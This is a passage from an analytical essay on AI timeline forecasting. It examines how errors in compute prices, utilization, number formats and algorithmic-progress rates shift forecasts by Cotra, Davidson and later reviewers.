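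| Leaving out one-third utilization | 3 | 4.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |
| V100's FP32 peak instead of its tensor-core peak | 8 | 7.5 years | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Cotra's 2022 revision | 9.4 | 8.1 years | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Highest instead of lowest GPT-3 cost estimate | 24 | 11.5 years | 3.5 years | 1.3 years |

The formula assumes steady growth, and the same error shifts the forecast by more years when growth slows. *Simplified bio-anchors* ignores algorithmic progress and lets spending level off at $1 billion or $100 billion. In the model's fastest scenario, spending triples every three years until it levels off, and FLOP per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. A tenfold error shifts the forecast by 3.5 years while spending is growing and by 7.7 years once it stops.

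### Checking the formula against a real model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to ask how quickly AI would go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The model multiplies physical compute by software quality to get effective compute, so a threefold error in the price of compute shifts the arrival date as much as a threefold error in the quality of algorithms.

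John Crox reviewed this model in 2025 in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. The original model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36, a 5,000-fold reduction. This change alone moved the date to 2032. At the original model's growth of about 2.5-fold a year, the formula gives a shift of 9.3 years, close to the eight years in the model.

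Crox also replaced the model's growth rates with data from Epoch AI, which showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year. This change alone moved the date to late 2034. Adding the 5,000-fold reduction moved it about six years earlier, to late 2028, although the formula gives only 3.4 years. A likely reason is that Davidson's model lets training use at most 10 percent of the world's AI computing, so growth slows once training reaches that limit.

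Disputes over number formats or utilization involve factors of 2 to 24, much less than a factor of 5,000. Crox's estimate of how much research AI could already automate is also hard to verify. Crox considered 1 to 10 percent plausible and acknowledged that the true value could lie outside that range.

### Constant errors and growing errors

If an analyst's FLOP per dollar is too low by a factor of three, it stays too low by that factor throughout the forecast, which delays the predicted date by a fixed amount. An error in a growth rate gets larger every year, so it affects forecasts of distant events more.

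Cotra's original figures for 2025 imply a purchase of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table shows how long it would take to grow from there to the lowest and highest median requirements from her neural network hypotheses. It uses yearly growth of 3.6-fold, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra and Davidson, and 10.7-fold.

| Requirement | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Difference | Effect of a 9.4-fold price error at 3.6-fold growth |
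|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 7.9 | 4.3 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^38 FLOP | 20.5 | 11.1 | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |

The growth error shifts the forecast by about twice as many years as the whole 2022 price revision for the lower requirement, and by more than five times as many for the higher one.

Most of that growth error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on Crox's review, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but expected algorithms to improve by only 30 percent a year. The actual figure was 200 percent, or threefold. Correcting only this input raises total growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold a year and removes 8.1 of the 9.4 years in the second row. Neither forecast allowed for longer training runs, which also added to the growth in compute.

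The review gives growth of about 12-fold, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model, so the forecasters' error may have been even larger. The 2.5 closely matches the 1.3 doublings a year calculated above. Astral Codex Ten doesn't explain why its 3.6 is higher, but both accounts have algorithms improving about threefold a year.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She then lowered the rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on one narrow benchmark. Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any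 other major part of the forecast.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated the pace by even more. Their median forecasts for prices, spending and algorithms add up to about one doubling a year, compared with 3.4 in recent data. They also underestimated what AI would achieve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

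Algorithmic progress is still the hardest of these rates to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3-fold or 4-fold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, by tracking the least compute that any model needed to reach a given capability. One reader objected that this result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models with unusually inefficient training. The objection is strong if the goal is to measure progress at the frontier of efficiency. Still, two analysts who assume 3-fold and 16-fold annual progress will disagree by a factor of 9.4, the size of Cotra's price revision, after 16 months.

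Growth also matters more than the starting price for Davidson's main question, which is how long AI takeoff will take. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that going from 20 percent automation to 100 percent takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. A constant price error moves the start and end of this period by about the same amount, so its length hardly changes. The period lasts ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year and less than four if it grows 10.7-fold, before counting any speedup from the AI systems themselves.

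### When the accounting changes the growth rate

An industry-wide shift to narrower number formats causes errors in estimates of growth. From the V100 in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, Nvidia's peak 16-bit speed grew 32-fold, while the peak speed in each chip's fastest format grew 280-fold. The difference is 0.35 doublings a year, nearly as much as Cotra's price trend. Adding it to her 1.3 doublings a year would shorten the wait for a 10^38 FLOP run from 29 years to 23.

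Ignoring this gain leads a forecaster to underestimate recent progress, but extrapolating it for long is a larger mistake. Over another 20 years, the extra 0.35 doublings a year would multiply speed 124-fold. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, this would take about seven more halvings, and a 4-bit format can be halved only twice.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model adds a separate growth term for specialized hardware and caps the total gain from it at 250-fold. The term covers narrower number formats along with improvements in memory and parallel computing. Its typical rate is 26 percent a year, which combines with general hardware progress of 30 percent to give 64 percent a year and shortens the doubling time for speed from 2.6 years to 1.4. At the typical rate, the specialized gain would take 24 years to reach the cap. (The published equation appears to contain a typo. It takes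 the larger of the accumulated gain and 250, which would give the full 250-fold gain from the start, whereas a cap requires the smaller.) The cap is sensible, although 250-fold is generous.

A forecast can also count gains from lower precision in the wrong trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it isn't software progress by this definition. A forecast that combines this definition with an FP32 price series misses the gain altogether.

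The gain from narrower number formats can also be counted as software progress when researchers work backward from prices. One estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the fall in the price of using AI models by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves about threefold a year for algorithms. If the hardware series missed a 27 percent yearly gain from narrower formats, the true figure for algorithms would be 2.4-fold. The total would still be right, but a forecaster who added a separate precision gain to the threefold figure would count that gain twice.

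Utilization can also change over time, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. It roughly doubled between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, which added 0.25 doublings a year to the growth in useful computation. From 40 percent, it could rise at most another 2.5-fold, which at recent growth rates would bring a forecast forward by less than five months.

A fall in utilization has no such limit. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown 7.8 percent a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar has grown 41 percent. In a job limited entirely by memory bandwidth, utilization would therefore fall by 24 percent a year, and a forecast based on peak speeds would overestimate growth by 0.39 doublings a year. The overestimate would be much smaller for ordinary pretraining than for reinforcement learning.

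Hardware designers are working against this trend. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that runs the memory-intensive and compute-intensive phases of a workload on separate sets of GPUs, each suited to its phase. This raises utilization considerably without changing peak FLOP/s, so a price series based on datasheets would show no improvement.
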